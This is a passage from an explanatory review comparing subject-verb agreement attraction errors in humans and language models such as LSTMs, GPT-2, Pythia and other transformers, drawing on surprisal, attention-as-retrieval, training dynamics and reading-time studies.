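The result for "musicians" puzzled Arehalli and Linzen. LSTMs seem to store the subject's number, and Wagers and colleagues had argued that errors in storing it should affect grammatical and ungrammatical sentences equally, yet the LSTMs were affected more in ungrammatical ones. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, which may be enough to explain the difference. If an attractor lowers the probability of "was" from 0.50 to 0.46 and raises that of "were" from 0.01 to 0.05, both probabilities change by 0.04, but the surprisal of "were" falls by 2.3 bits while that of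 "was" rises by only 0.12 bits.

A model can therefore show the asymmetry without retrieving anything at the verb. This also weakens the argument from human reading times. If readers are merely uncertain about the subject's number, and their reading times follow surprisal, they should also show much more attraction in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones.

### Attention as retrieval from memory

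The retrieval explanation has a natural counterpart in transformer attention. An attention head compares a query from the current word with a key from each earlier word and draws the most information from the words that match best. In 2021, Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis proposed that the query works like the features a reader searches for, and the keys like the features of nouns in memory. They found a head in GPT-2 whose attention at the verb fits the retrieval explanation. According to *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), they also reproduced the human reading-time effects using surprisal.

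These two results together do not establish a single mechanism. GPT-2 calculates the probability of "are" at the previous word, before it processes the verb, so its attention at "are" cannot have influenced that probability. Attention to a noun also does not show that the model uses it as the subject. For instance, redirecting four of GPT-2's subject heads had no clearly greater effect than redirecting random heads.

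Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, also object that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which would mean 144 retrievals for every word, while theories of human memory allow only one or two. One head might also find subjects by number and another by meaning, and it is unclear how to combine them into a single measure of difficulty.

They therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head. At each word, the network retrieves one weighted mixture of the vectors stored for earlier words. They used a simple recurrent design without an LSTM's memory cells so that the network would have to rely on retrieval for distant words. They trained 15 versions of the network on about 103 million words from Wikipedia, and ten of these versions also learned to predict grammatical labels.

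Across about 17,000 subject-verb pairs, the head gave the subject its highest weight far more often than chance, although nobody had trained it to. The model also reproduced human attraction effects for both number and meaning. In attraction by meaning, for example, people find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "The drawer with the handle cut the bread", because knives can cut bread.

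The experiment shows that a limit of one retrieval per word is enough to produce attraction errors, but not that the limit is necessary, since GPT-2 has 144 heads and also makes these errors.

### Moving the attractor away from the verb

Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, changed the attractor's distance from the verb while keeping the sentence equally long:

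- Near: The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs.
- Far: The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs.

Fifty-four people read the sentences one word at a time and judged whether each sentence was grammatical. The analysis used the answers of 34 of them. The study also tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a version of Google's T5 trained to correct grammar.

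People and models both made more errors when the attractor was next to the verb. In that position, a number mismatch between the two nouns raised the human error rate (p < 0.001), but it had no significant effect when the attractor was further away (p = 0.14). With the attractor next to the verb, the models' accuracy fell close to chance, while people still mostly gave the right answer.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues suggest that models and people are both sensitive to how likely one word is to follow another. In "The writers who like the happy young editor cries", for example, "editor cries" looks fine by itself, although the verb should agree with "writers". They acknowledge that memory retrieval could also explain the human result if nouns fade from memory with distance.

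The finding that people did better than the models is less certain than the finding that distance affects both. Participants received feedback after every sentence, and the main analysis excluded anyone below 70% accuracy, although the results for all 54 participants were consistent with that analysis. T5 judged whole sentences, as people did, but GPT-Neo only compared the two verb forms.

### Eleven transformers and human reading times

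The most extensive recent comparison is *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, from March 2026. It tests eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters on the sentences and reading times of Wagers and colleagues.

For prepositional phrases, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", the models matched people well. The plural attractor made the wrong verb, "were", less surprising in all eleven models, by 2.4 bits on average. It had no significant average effect on "was" in the grammatical version, but this part of the match is easy to achieve because surprisal is logarithmic. The wrong verb was so improbable that even if its entire gain in probability had come from "was", the surprisal of "was" would have risen by only about 0.04 bits.

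No model reproduced the whole human pattern, however, for relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", and results differed between models. Eight models showed the human effect, in which the plural "marines" makes the ungrammatical "want" less surprising. But in ten models, "want" was also less surprising after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". People show no such effect, and attraction would predict the opposite. The researchers conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process such sentences.

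This conclusion is fair for reading times but does not carry over directly to agreement. With a plural subject, the singular "marine" lowered the surprisal of both "want" and "wants" by about 0.8 bits on average, so both forms became more expected but the preference between them did not change. With a singular subject, the plural "marines" reduced the preference for the right form by 1.0 bit. Averaged over the models, attraction in the choice of verb form therefore appears with singular subjects but not with plural ones, as in people.

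### Attraction during training

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked attraction during the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs per size and scored each combination of singular and plural nouns separately.

At first, the models favoured whichever verb form was more frequent. For "is" and "are", they almost always favoured "is"; for most other verbs, they favoured the plural form. Between about training steps 128 and 512, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy on "are" rose sharply when that noun was plural, while accuracy on "is" fell when a plural attractor followed a singular subject. After that, accuracy improved for all combinations.

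The average can hide this change completely, as the next table shows for two simplified strategies.

| Words before the verb | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | right | right |
| The key to the cabinets | right | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinet | wrong | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinets | wrong | right |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A model that switched from one strategy to the other would change its answer in half the cases, but its average would stay the same. Michaelov and Arnett link the sequence to earlier findings that transformers first learn the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer strings of words. They call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only attractors in prepositional phrases.

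Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide evidence on whether the nearest noun's influence disappears as training continues. They patched the model's state at the attractor with the state from a matched control prompt. This shifted the model slightly toward the correct verb at every checkpoint, by 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end of training. In their main task, choosing between two names, patching the repeated name helped early in training but greatly hurt performance at the end, a reversal that did not occur for agreement.

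An attractor's effect can stay the same while a model's accuracy changes greatly. An effect of 0.02 can change the model's choice when it barely prefers one verb form, but rarely matters if the subject's influence later grows. The attractor's influence may therefore persist but be outweighed by a stronger signal from the subject. This would fit the recurrent network, which has both short-range and long-range units.

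### When an error is a failure of performance

Linguists usually treat human attraction errors as mistakes in performance by speakers who know the rule. In both psychological explanations, speakers apply the right rule, but they apply it either to a subject phrase they have stored with the wrong number or to the wrong noun. Readers also slow down at a wrong verb, which is separate evidence that they know which form to expect. Linzen and Leonard's participants made only moderately fewer errors with unlimited time, so time pressure is not the main cause.

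To justify the same reading for a model, researchers would have to find a component that identifies the right verb form and something separate that interferes with it. The recurrent network offers some support, because its long-range units usually held the right number even when it chose the wrong verb, and its short-range units are a plausible source of interference. But in sentences where the model chose the wrong verb, Giulianelli and colleagues' probes were already less accurate at the subject, which looks more like an error in storing the number.

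Arehalli and Linzen suggest another way to distinguish occasional errors from a consistent preference for the wrong verb. Suppose "is" is correct, and a model gives "is" 80% and "are" 20% of the probability they share. If it picks a form at random with these probabilities, it is wrong 20% of the time, like a speaker who makes occasional slips. If it could draw many times and keep the more common form, it would almost always be right. This cannot show that the model knows a rule, because a collection of cues could also produce the 80%.

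The performance reading, on which a model has learned the rule but sometimes misapplies it, fails if the same procedure produces both the errors and the correct answers. Linzen and Leonard's networks used clause length to determine whether a relative clause had ended. This cue led to the right verb after long clauses and the wrong one inside them. The errors provide no evidence that the networks also tracked the clause boundary correctly and that the length cue overrode this information, so these networks seem to have learned something different from the English rule.

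A language model may also make attraction errors because it has learned to predict human errors. The March 2026 comparison raises this possibility. If writers sometimes put "are" after "The key to the cabinets", a model that predicts text perfectly should give "are" some probability there, even though it is ungrammatical.

Imitation of errors in the training text could explain a small shift toward the wrong verb more easily than a consistent preference for it. In the March 2026 comparison, the right verb after a singular subject was on average about 150 times as likely as the wrong one without attraction, and about 31 times as likely with it. The wrong verb's share rose from about 0.7% to 3%, well below the 13% that people produce in speech experiments. Imitation might account for that rise, but it cannot easily explain why GPT-2 usually prefers the wrong verb in some nested clauses, unless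 writers also make that error most of the time.

An intervention could test the performance reading more directly if it did not supply the right answer. Giulianelli and colleagues' correction used the verb's true number, and Lu and colleagues had to know which noun was the attractor to block its influence. Removing the ten short-range units from the recurrent network requires neither piece of information. If the network then produced the right verb in sentences with attractors that it had previously got wrong, it would already have encoded the subject's number, and the short-range units would have kept it from using that information.
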